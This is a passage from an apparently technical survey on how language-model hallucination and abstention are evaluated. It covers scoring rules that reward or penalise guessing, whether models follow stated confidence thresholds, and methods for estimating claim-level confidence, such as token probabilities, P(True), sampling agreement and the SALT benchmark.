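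*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench's 10-point scale may still encourage guessing, because a reply of "I don't know" doesn't help the user and would probably earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

Accuracy can also misrepresent what a model knows. In Kalai and colleagues' own run of SimpleQA's short questions, o4-mini was again more accurate than the more cautious GPT-5-mini, at 20.6% against 16.0%. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini averages −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When the prompt explained that only correct answers would count and told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining.

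That instruction is an open rubric, a scoring rule stated in the prompt along with the question. Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, but benchmark designers who do the same have usually left the penalty out of the prompt, so the model could not take it into account. A prompt might say, for example, that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The model should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and an evaluator can vary the figure to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

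In a case study, Kalai and colleagues asked four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations: the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score without this check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
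|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at the first column would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check helped at every penalty. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rubric there forbade abstaining and the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

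Much of the improvement in incentives comes from the penalty alone. A penalty of 1 favours the check even when the rule is not stated, and the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule helped the models without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering.

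Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts, so an evaluation that doesn't state one is closer to ordinary use.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

An open rubric only tests judgment if the model applies the rule it is given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined this in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using short factual questions. A model complies with a threshold $t$ if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds $t$. Researchers cannot observe that probability directly, but if it does not depend on $t$, they can check two consequences of compliance. The model should not answer more questions as $t$ rises, and it should not answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold.

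Many of the models failed both checks. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have stayed the same or gone up. On average, models made inconsistent decisions across five thresholds on 13.5% of their questions, and one model did so on 40%.

Prompt wording had a much larger effect. At $t = 0.75$, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one point. An evaluator who saw only the rise to 91% might wrongly conclude that the scoring rule had made the models cautious.

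A model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct would rightly abstain at every threshold, so the flat rate of about 91% does not by itself prove that the models ignored $t$. Moon therefore ran another test in which the prompt showed the model its own answer and stated the probability that it was correct. The model only had to compare that probability with $t$. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. The test does not isolate the comparison perfectly, because some of the models also used their own judgment of the answer.

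GPT-5 mini, a commercial model, also had trouble following a scoring rule. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told it that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for abstaining. Under this rule, answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 70% confident. The model withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points moves the break-even confidence above 99%, but the model still withheld only 47%. It responded much more to the reward for abstaining. But when abstaining earned 40 points, more than any answer could, it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

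These results show that a change in abstention under an open rubric can come from the wording, so an evaluator should vary only the threshold in the prompt. The results don't contradict the case study, in which larger models abstained more at higher thresholds.

An operator can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the probability it gave to "yes" into a calibrated confidence score, and released the answer only if the score exceeded $t$. At $t = 0.5$, this released 46% of the answers with an accuracy of 71%. Under the "I abstain" instruction, the models answered 7% of the questions with an accuracy of 82%. The external threshold had the higher gain, 0.092 against 0.025, because it released many more answers.

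The external threshold's advantage depended on having suitable labelled questions. At $t = 0.75$, it did worse than never answering when the labels came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

Training a model to follow the rule helped only partly. One model that Moon trained at two thresholds answered 17% of questions at $t = 0.3$, a threshold not used in its training, and 31% at the stricter $t = 0.5$. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as $t$ rose, but adding a request to keep replies to a few words made it answer 93% of questions at $t = 0.75$, where it had previously abstained on nearly all.

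### Coverage in a long answer

All of these experiments treat an answer as a single unit. A biography contains many claims, so a researcher also has to decide how to count them when measuring coverage. In the ten-claim example, every claim counts equally, so keeping seven gives 70% coverage. But equal weighting counts "Earhart was a person" as much as her date of birth, so a policy could keep its coverage high by withholding only the specific claims.

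Goren and colleagues instead weight each claim by how much it narrows down the possibilities. For a claim $c$ about a person, let $E$ be the set of all people and $E_c$ the set of people for whom the same statement would be true. The information in the claim is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

where the bars denote the size of a set. A claim that is true of everyone has an information value of 0, and one that is true of exactly one person has a value of 1. The sizes come from Wikidata, a public database that listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has a value of 0.39 and "born in England" a value of 0.28. Coverage is the total information in the edited text divided by the total in the original.

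This measure gives partial credit for a vaguer statement. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information in the claim, while deleting the claim keeps none. The measure can also change the coverage of a policy that only deletes claims. If the seven kept claims have a value of 0.2 each and the three withheld claims 0.6 each, coverage is 44%, compared with 70% when every claim counts equally.

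The values are rough because Wikidata is incomplete. If Wikidata listed only a fifth of the people born in London that it should, with the total number of people unchanged, the correct value for "born in London" would be 0.29, almost the same as the value for England. The sum can also count information twice, since a text that says someone was born in London and in England gets credit for both, although the first implies the second. A rare fact also scores highly even if no reader would care about it. Goren and colleagues compared their values with web research and human judgments and consider them good enough for their experiments, but not a universal definition of information.

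Averaging risk raises a similar problem. Suppose one biography has 4 false claims out of 40 and another has 4 out of 5. Pooling all 45 claims gives a risk of 18%, which is the chance that a claim picked at random is false. Averaging the two biographies' risks gives 45%, which is the expected risk of a biography picked at random. A study needs to report which figure it uses.

### Ranking within one answer and across answers

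A confidence score can have a high AUROC across many biographies even if it can't separate true claims from false ones within any single biography. Suppose a model writes ten claims about a famous person, nine of them true, and ten about an obscure person, two of them true. It gives every claim about the famous person a score of 0.9 and every claim about the obscure person a score of 0.4. Within each biography all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. But when a researcher pools the twenty claims, the AUROC is 0.85, because in most pairs of a true and a false claim, the true one is about the famous person and the false one is about the obscure person.

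Studies of long answers sometimes call the pooled figure macro-AUROC and the within-answer figure micro-AUROC. Elsewhere in machine learning, "micro" usually means pooled, so the labels are ambiguous unless defined.

The relevant figure depends on the use. An operator who applies one threshold to all biographies needs a good pooled ranking to keep the overall risk down. In the example, though, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 would release all of one biography and withhold all of the other. This amounts to abstaining on entire answers, which doesn't help a reader find the one false claim about the famous person.

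The gap between the two figures can be large. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared several attempts by a model at each of many reasoning problems. One score based on token certainty had an AUROC of 0.80 for pairs of attempts at different problems and 0.58 for pairs at the same problem. Since 99% of the pairs involved different problems, the pooled figure was also 0.80. The study scored whole attempts, but the same arithmetic applies to claims within a biography.

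Pooling can even reverse a comparison between two methods, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns. Its multimodal test set combines groups of questions with accuracies from about 40% to over 80%. A method can get a high pooled AUROC merely by detecting which group a question belongs to, so the paper averages each group's results instead.

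For long outputs, the size of the unit being scored also matters. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) used tasks whose answers a program can check, such as multiplying matrices and translating DNA sequences. The confidence scores of right and wrong items overlapped heavily, and the models' scores were better at ranking whole lines by correctness than single items. This difference was smaller for DNA translation than for retrieving several facts from a text. A result for lines or sentences may therefore not carry over to the claims inside them.

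### Comparing policies at the same coverage

Policies often differ in how much they withhold, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Zong and colleagues told Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to say "I don't know" when uncertain. It answered 0.2% of PopQA's short questions, and 12% of those answers were wrong. With their own prompt, I-CALM, it answered 45% of the questions, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

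The remedy is to compare policies at matched coverage. If one policy has an adjustable threshold, the researcher sets it so that both policies release the same share of answers, then compares their errors. Goren and colleagues do this for methods that produce a single edited text rather than a curve. They compare methods that do produce curves by computing AURC only over the range of coverage that both methods can reach, so AURCs from different comparisons are not interchangeable. For example, their own method, which replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, has an AURC of 0.075 on GPT-5.2's biographies when compared with deletion, and 0.035 on the same biographies when compared with free rewriting.

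Comparing policies at matched coverage doesn't show whether the withheld answers would have been wrong. I-CALM's evaluation therefore asks the model for its best guess after every abstention and marks the guess. Error capture is the share of all wrong answers that the model withheld at first, and correct-answer retention is the share of all right answers that it gave at first. The score $J$ is their sum minus 1. It is 1 if the model withholds exactly its errors and around 0 if it abstains at random.

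A policy that keeps seven of the ten claims withholds two of the three errors and keeps six of the seven true claims, so $J$ is 0.52. A policy that keeps only two claims withholds the same two errors but keeps only one true claim, so $J$ is −0.19.

The I-CALM prompt contains a request for a confidence score, the points for right, wrong and withheld answers, and five principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, Zong and colleagues compared it at matched coverage with withholding answers when the model's stated confidence fell below a threshold. I-CALM had a higher $J$ for Llama-3-8B (0.49 against 0.28) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33), but the threshold did slightly better for GPT-5 mini (0.48 against 0.44).

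$J$ also has a weakness, because it depends on forced guesses that the user never sees. With Gemini, the plain "I don't know" instruction and I-CALM both led the model to answer about 70% of the questions and get about 32% of those answers wrong. A user would have noticed little difference, yet $J$ was 0.31 for the plain instruction and 0.38 for I-CALM. The reported rates imply that the forced guesses were right about 31% of the time with the plain instruction and 22% with I-CALM. I-CALM may have improved the choice of which questions to decline, or its prompt may have made the guesses worse. The second explanation remains possible because total accuracy, counting the guesses, was 57% with the plain instruction and 54% with I-CALM.

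When a policy deletes claims from the finished draft of a long answer, the researcher can check those claims directly, so the forced guess is unnecessary. If the model instead omits claims as it writes, the omissions are harder to identify. Zong and colleagues tested only short answers and left answers with several claims to later work.

### When some errors cost more than others

Penalty scoring subtracts the same amount for every error, even though a wrong birth date and a wrong drug dose do different amounts of harm. The definition of selective risk allows penalties to differ. The loss $\ell$ is usually 0 or 1, but *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends measures that also allow other losses. In the ten-claim example, the seven most confident claims include six true ones, worth one point each, and an error at rank 2. Releasing all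 seven is worthwhile if the penalty for that error is 3 points, but if it is 20, withholding everything would score better.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty $L$ for a mistake. Half the questions have a verifiable answer, and half come from AbstentionBench and call for a refusal or a request for clarification. From groups of four questions, language models picked the one where a mistake would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into penalties, and people checked a selection.

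A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $L$. Declining a question that has no definite answer also earns 1 point, but declining an answerable one costs $C_R$, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. For an answerable question, the model should answer if $p - (1-p)L \ge -C_R$, which gives

$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}$$

With $L = 9$ and no charge for declining, the confidence threshold is 0.9, as under the ordinary penalty rule. Raising the charge to $C_R = 2$, the value Lei and colleagues use, lowers the threshold to 0.7. A single threshold for all questions is therefore too strict for some and too lenient for others.

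UtilityAUC is a summary measure that works like AURC but uses points instead of error rates. At each cut-off, it keeps the highest-scoring responses and replaces the rest with abstentions. The points are averaged over all cut-offs and rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score on the same questions and 1 is the highest. A model that makes mistakes therefore scores below 1 even if it ranks its own answers perfectly. Among 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75%, but a UtilityAUC of only 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.82, with an accuracy of 62%. It answered less often, avoided more of the heavily penalized mistakes and declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

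The comparison is weak evidence of how well these models rank their own answers. Lei and colleagues used only the model's choice to answer or decline as its confidence score, because confidence was hard to obtain from commercial systems. Half of the questions should be declined, so the results also depend heavily on recognizing unanswerable questions, which is a different skill from spotting one's own likely errors. One skill can improve while the other gets worse. When MiMo V2.5 reasoned at length before replying, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82% to 58%, and its UtilityAUC fell from 0.75 to 0.69.

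## Estimating confidence in each part of a long answer

An abstention policy needs a confidence score for every claim in a biography before it can apply a threshold. The methods in this section compute these scores from a model's output alone, using the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, its reply to a question about its own answer, or a comparison of several answers to the same prompt. Probes, which use a model's internal activations instead, come later. The methods in this section range from needing almost no extra computation to needing hundreds of extra model calls per answer, and studies differ on which one ranks claims best.

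### Combining token probabilities

A claim usually spans several tokens, so a researcher has to combine their probabilities into one number. For a claim of $k$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, three common choices are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j, \qquad \text{log sum} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j, \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j\right)$$

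The log sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so it ranks claims exactly as the product does. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so a low value means high confidence. These scores can disagree about which of two claims is safer:

| Claim | Token probabilities | Mean | Log sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three tokens at 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.67 | 1.25 |
| B | Nine tokens at 0.99, one at 0.4 | 0.93 | −1.01 | 1.11 |

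Claim B scores better on the mean and the perplexity because its nine high-probability tokens outweigh the low-probability one. Claim A scores better on the log sum, but the log sum falls with every extra token, so a long claim looks doubtful even when each word is nearly certain. The lowest token probability avoids both problems but depends entirely on one token.

Entropy takes into account the tokens that the model could have written instead. At position $j$ it is

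$$H_j = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the token that the model wrote had a probability of 0.5. If a single rival had the other half, the entropy is 0.69. If 50 rivals had 0.01 each, it is 2.65. A researcher then takes the mean or the maximum over the claim's tokens.

These scores take almost no extra computation when a claim is a run of the model's own tokens, but rewritten claims are harder to score. Goren and colleagues fed each rewritten claim back into the model to get the claim's token probabilities. They could not use the probabilities from the rewriting step because those depend on the rewriting instructions and reflect little of the model's confidence in the original answer. Feeding the claims back takes extra computation but doesn't require generating new text, and the resulting scores only approximate the original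 ones.

### Discounting uncertainty about wording

A low token probability sometimes means only that the sentence could continue in several good ways. After "Earhart was an American", a model might give "aviator" a probability of 0.5, "pilot" 0.4 and "nurse" 0.1. Most of the uncertainty is about which word to use rather than what Earhart's profession was.

Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to remove this kind of uncertainty. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, describe how it works. At each position, the method takes the most probable alternatives to the chosen token. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, then sorts them into those that agree with the chosen token and those that contradict it. The confidence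 at that position is

$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree}) + P(\text{contradict})}$$

where the chosen token counts as agreeing with itself. In the example, "aviator" and "pilot" agree and "nurse" contradicts them, so the confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The fraction excludes alternatives that neither imply nor contradict the claim. Suppose that after "Earhart was born in", the model gives "1897" a probability of 0.5, "Kansas" 0.4 and "1898" 0.1. "Kansas" is excluded because it is compatible with a birth in 1897 but doesn't imply it, so the confidence in "1897" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

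The score for a longer text is the product of its tokens' confidences. Checking ten alternatives at each position of a 20-token claim takes 200 NLI comparisons, and Müller and colleagues found that a single wrong one can dominate the product. The product also shrinks quickly with length. If every token has a confidence of 0.99, a ten-token claim scores 0.90, but a 1,000-token answer scores 0.00004. The method therefore suits single claims, for which Fadeeva and colleagues designed it, much better than whole answers.

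### Asking the model about its own answer

A researcher can also ask the model to rate its confidence in each claim. In the prompt that Goren and colleagues use, the model receives the full list of claims from its answer and, for each one, writes one to three sentences of reasoning followed by a confidence between 0 and 100. This takes one extra reply, which can be longer than the original answer, but it works with commercial systems that don't reveal token probabilities. Its main weakness is that models tend to give the same few high numbers, which makes it hard to separate claims with a threshold.

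P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets a finer scale by using the probability of the model's reply instead of the reply itself. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask a model whether its answer is correct, allow only "Yes" or "No", and compute

$$c = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The model has to process the question and its answer again, but it generates only one token.

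Xie and colleagues tested this on five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA's short quiz questions, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, which is good by the standards of the field. Calibration was poor, with an ECE between 0.18 and 0.41. An operator could use the scores to rank answers, but they are not reliable estimates of the chance that an answer is correct.

### Sampling several answers

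Sampling methods rely on the fact that models tend to repeat facts they have learned well and vary their guesses. If a model writes ten biographies of Earhart and gives her birthplace as Kansas in all of them, the claim is more likely to be right than if the birthplace keeps changing. SelfCheckGPT (2023) checks each sentence of an answer against further samples in this way. These methods don't need token probabilities, so they also work with commercial systems that don't provide them.

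LUQ, a version for long text, uses an NLI model to compare each sentence with every sampled answer. In the notation of Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, the confidence in a sentence or claim $s$, given $m$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{p_e(y_j, s)}{p_e(y_j, s) + p_c(y_j, s)}$$

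where $p_e$ is the estimated probability that the sampled answer implies $s$ and $p_c$ the probability that it contradicts $s$.

Unlike a sampled quiz answer, a sampled biography may not mention the claim at all. Suppose the NLI model estimates a 2% chance that such a sample implies the claim, a 2% chance that it contradicts it and a 96% chance of neither. LUQ gives the sample a score of 0.50, while $p_e$ alone would give 0.02 and $1 - p_c$ would give 0.98. A detail that the language model rarely mentions can therefore look doubtful, neutral or safe, depending on the formula.

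#### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the answers to one question differ in meaning. For a long answer, a language model first turns a claim into a question, such as "In what year was Amelia Earhart born?" The model under test answers the question several times. The method then groups answers that imply each other and computes

$$SE = -\sum_{g} P(g) \log P(g)$$

where $P(g)$ is the share of answers in group $g$. Suppose ten answers come back as follows:

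- Five are "1897".
- Two are "She was born in 1897".
- Two are "1898".
- One is "1895".

The first seven answers mean the same thing, so the groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Dividing 0.80 by 2.30 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score of 0.65. If the method treated the two wordings of 1897 as different answers, the entropy would be 1.22, and the score would greatly understate the model's confidence.

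Semantic entropy measures how much the answers to a question vary in meaning, so the original claim needs a separate check. The question-based scores that Bouchard and colleagues define compare the new answers only with one another. If a biography wrongly gives 1898 but the model answers "1897" every time, the answers agree perfectly and the false claim gets the highest possible confidence score. Comparing the new answers with the original claim would expose the conflict.

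#### Costs and results

The cost of sampling depends on the design. Take a biography with 30 claims and ten further samples:

- Checking each claim directly against each sample takes ten extra biographies and 300 NLI comparisons.
- Splitting the samples into claims as well, and matching each original claim with the most similar one in every sample, takes about 9,000 comparisons if every sample also has 30 claims.
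- Asking a separate question about each claim takes 30 generated questions and 300 short answers.

Another method builds a network that links each claim to every sample that implies it, then scores each claim by how central it is. The simplest measure of centrality, the number of links, is equivalent to the direct check.

Bouchard and colleagues compared these designs on long answers, including answers to 400 new questions about science and geography. The direct check did at least as well as the more complex methods, so their extra comparisons and questions seem hard to justify. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. A more basic problem is that all sampling methods give a high score to a false claim that the model repeats in every sample.

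### SALT: long answers that a program can mark

Comparing confidence scores on biographies requires a claim checker, and the checker's mistakes can change which score looks best. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this problem with a benchmark called SALT. A program generates each problem along with its only correct answer, and then marks every item in the model's answer by exact match. The main analysis uses six tasks:

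| Task | What the model has to write | Problems | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The partner of each letter in a DNA sequence (A for T, C for G and the reverse) | 300 | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of each variable that follows from some formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as animals, in order | 300 | 6,000 |
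| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |

DNA answers have about 97 items on average and matrix multiplication answers have fewer than three, yet each task counts equally in the overall averages. Two other tasks, mazes and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, had data from too few models for the main analysis.

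The researchers tested more than 50 models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to commercial systems such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Precision, the share of correct items in an answer, averaged 68% on the code task but only 38% on DNA translation, although the DNA rule is trivial.

Part of the reason may be that SALT compares items by position. A model that skips one letter of a DNA sequence puts every later letter in the wrong place, so most of them count as errors. When the researchers aligned each answer with the correct one before marking it, precision rose, most noticeably in logic. They kept the strict marking for the main results because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still a mistake.

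#### How well the scores rank items

Within single answers, AUROC for many models lay between 0.45 and 0.7. At the lower end, confidence scores separated a model's right items from its wrong ones no better than chance. Strict marking may make the scores look worse than they are, because a letter copied correctly but one place too early counts as a confident mistake.

As described earlier, confidence estimates ranked whole lines better than single items in pooled answers. This difference was far too consistent across models to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. An operator's policy can therefore find a bad line more reliably than a bad item, but withholding the line also discards anything correct in it.

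The researchers also compared eight token-based scores with P(True) and stated confidence, using more than 500 matched results for each pair of scores. The token-based scores were significantly better at both ranking and calibration, and the log sum ranked items best. This may be because SALT's items are short and differ in length mainly when their content does. For example, a number with more digits takes more tokens and also offers more chances for error. The log sum's length penalty might therefore help on SALT, while in ordinary prose it could simply lower the scores of wordy claims.

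Calibration got worse as answers went on. With mean token probability as the confidence score, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. The models made more errors later in their answers, but their token probabilities evidently did not fall enough to match.

A common way to recalibrate scores is to sort them into bins and replace each score with the share of correct items in its bin, measured on separate data. This gave the lowest ECE of the methods tested, but it lowered AUROC because every item in a bin gets the same score, which loses the original order within the bin. An operator who plans to set a threshold should therefore check that recalibration has not made the ranking worse.

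#### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers compared them with instruction-tuned models of the same design and size, and also tested the effect of asking ordinary models to think step by step. They report that reasoning raised precision by 78% and reduced calibration error by 61%, but lowered AUROC by 23%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to about 0.58.

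The size of the fall in AUROC is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives much smaller median declines: about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompting and 12% for the two combined. A 5% decline would only lower an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.71. AUROC falls in every comparison, but the headline figure probably overstates the fall for a typical model.

Reasoning models were better calibrated only because they were more accurate. Once the researchers took precision into account, these models were no better calibrated than the others. But among the 16 models with a precision of at least 60%, the more accurate ones had larger calibration errors.

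A reasoning model with a lower AUROC is not necessarily the worse choice. If its precision is 71% rather than 40%, it makes about half as many errors before any abstention. But the remaining errors are harder to find with a threshold, so abstention will probably remove a smaller share of them.

### Separating past errors from length

Models in SALT were more accurate early in an answer than late. They also did worse after making mistakes. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. The pattern held for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, although it was weaker in the code task.

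This correlation has several possible explanations. Earlier mistakes might cause later ones, for example because the model continues from its own faulty text. A hard problem might produce errors throughout the answer. Later items might be harder because they have more text before them. Under strict marking, one skipped item also makes many later ones count as wrong.

To test the first explanation, the researchers edited the models' own answers to DNA translation problems, where the right letter at each position depends only on the input. For example, if a model had written 40 letters and 36 were right, they might change ten of the right letters to wrong ones, lowering the share of right letters from 90% to 65%, and have the model write the 41st letter again. In other trials they corrected wrong letters. They then compared each new letter with the one the same model wrote at that position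 after the unedited text. The difficulty of the problem and the number of preceding letters were the same in both cases.

The edits showed that earlier errors cause later ones in this task. Adding errors lowered the chance that the next letter was right by 21 percentage points on average, while correcting errors raised it by 8 points. Both figures control for changes to the last ten letters, which had a separate effect. The share of correct letters across the whole text mattered about twice as much as the share among the last ten.

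The researchers estimated the effect of length with a statistical model that holds the share of correct earlier letters fixed; they did not vary length experimentally. Longer answers were less accurate, but 95% of the decline happened within the first 67 letters. They conclude that earlier errors are the main cause of lower accuracy and that length has a limited additional effect.

When an answer has no errors so far, the statistical model predicts that the next letter has a 92% chance of being correct near the start and only about a 23% chance at the greatest lengths. The prediction is uncertain because few models would produce a long text without errors. Still, it suggests that getting the early part of a long answer right would not be enough to keep the whole answer accurate.

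The experiment matters for abstention because most policies remove claims after the model has finished writing. If biographies behave like DNA translations, removing an early false claim from a finished draft leaves behind any later errors the claim caused. Correcting the claim while the model is still writing might prevent some of them. The evidence is indirect because the researchers placed errors at random, while errors in a biography tend to follow a theme.

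### Agreement between long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues studied 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, written by 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The average length ranged from 286 tokens for simple arithmetic word problems to 2,403 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each answer leads to one conclusion that a program or a language model can check, so the researchers scored whole answers rather than the separate claims inside them.

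The models answered every question ten times. The confidence in an answer was the share of the ten that reached the same conclusion. If eight calculations end in 42 and two end in 45, the answer 42 gets a confidence of 0.8 and 45 gets 0.2. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, which avoids bias towards a particular letter.

Müller and colleagues compared this score with stated confidence, P(True) and claim-conditioned probability on the same answers. Only agreement was well calibrated. The other three failed in different ways:

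- Stated confidence was nearly always one of a few high numbers, whether or not the answer was right.
- P(True) was close to 1 for most answers in many models.
- Claim-conditioned probability was close to 0, because the method multiplies a factor for every token.

A separate experiment with one-letter answers helps explain the failure of P(True). Most instruction-tuned models, except the Mistral models, put nearly all the probability on one option, even when they were wrong. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 left more probability on the other options. P(True) depends on the probabilities of two such labels, so it becomes uninformative when they are close to 0 and 1.

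The results support agreement as a source of calibrated confidence, but they are weaker evidence of its value for abstention. Müller and colleagues aimed to measure calibration rather than ranking, and did not use AUROC to judge the methods. They also chose questions whose conclusions, such as numbers, are easy to compare. Matching the claims in two biographies is harder because it requires another model, which makes its own mistakes.

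The computation required is another obstacle. Müller and colleagues decided against using semantic entropy on individual claims because splitting a scientific answer often produced tens or hundreds of trivial claims, each needing its own model calls. Even their simpler method requires ten full answers per question.

### Stated confidence or token probabilities?

SALT favours token-based scores over stated confidence, but Goren and colleagues found the reverse. Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. Goren and colleagues tested three kinds of score on biographies by the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. The AURC figures show how well each score guided their method of replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones.

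| Score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.443 |
| Average log-probability, the best token-based score | 0.69 | 0.523 |
| P(True) | 0.35 | 0.694 |

An AUROC of 0.35 means that P(True) usually gave false claims higher scores than true ones. Reversing the score would have produced an AUROC of 0.65. Xie and colleagues found values of at least 0.75 for a similar score on short quiz answers, so results for this method don't always carry over from one setting to another.

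No study has yet explained why SALT and Goren and colleagues disagree, but one possible reason is that they scored different units. Each SALT item is a piece of the model's original answer, so its token probabilities are the ones the model assigned when writing it. Goren and colleagues scored rewritten claims, whose probabilities partly reflect the new wording. This would weaken token-based scores in their study but not affect stated confidence.

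The content also differs. A model can judge "Amelia Earhart was born in Kansas" in isolation, using what it learned in training, but to judge the 60th letter of a DNA translation, it has to find the right place in the input and redo the step. Stated confidence might therefore work better for facts than for items in a long computation. SALT's own results suggest that its findings may not carry over to factual questions. Its ranking of token-based scores agreed fairly well with their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

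The choice of model may also have favoured stated confidence. Goren and colleagues made this comparison with only one model, from the gpt-oss family, in which Müller and colleagues found collapsed token probabilities. That family's stated confidence was also somewhat more informative than other models' on the hardest science questions. SALT's conclusion, by contrast, is based on dozens of models, many of them small and most not specially trained in reasoning.

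Finally, the labels may be biased. Goren and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b both to write the biographies and to run the agent that checked them against Wikipedia. Measured against human labels on a sample of 500 statements, the agent had a precision of 92% and a recall of 91%. But the remaining errors could favour stated confidence, a risk that Santilli and colleagues warn of when one model both judges the answers and supplies the scores. SALT avoids this risk because a program marks the answers.

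Both studies include gpt-oss-120b, so some of these explanations are easy to test. If stated confidence also beats token probabilities for that model on SALT, the choice of model probably explains much of the disagreement. If token probabilities do better, the difference more likely comes from the units, the content or the labels. Neither result can be safely applied to a different setting, so an operator who has to choose now can compare both scores on a few hundred human-checked claims from the intended model and subject.

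## Why confident errors pass confidence checks

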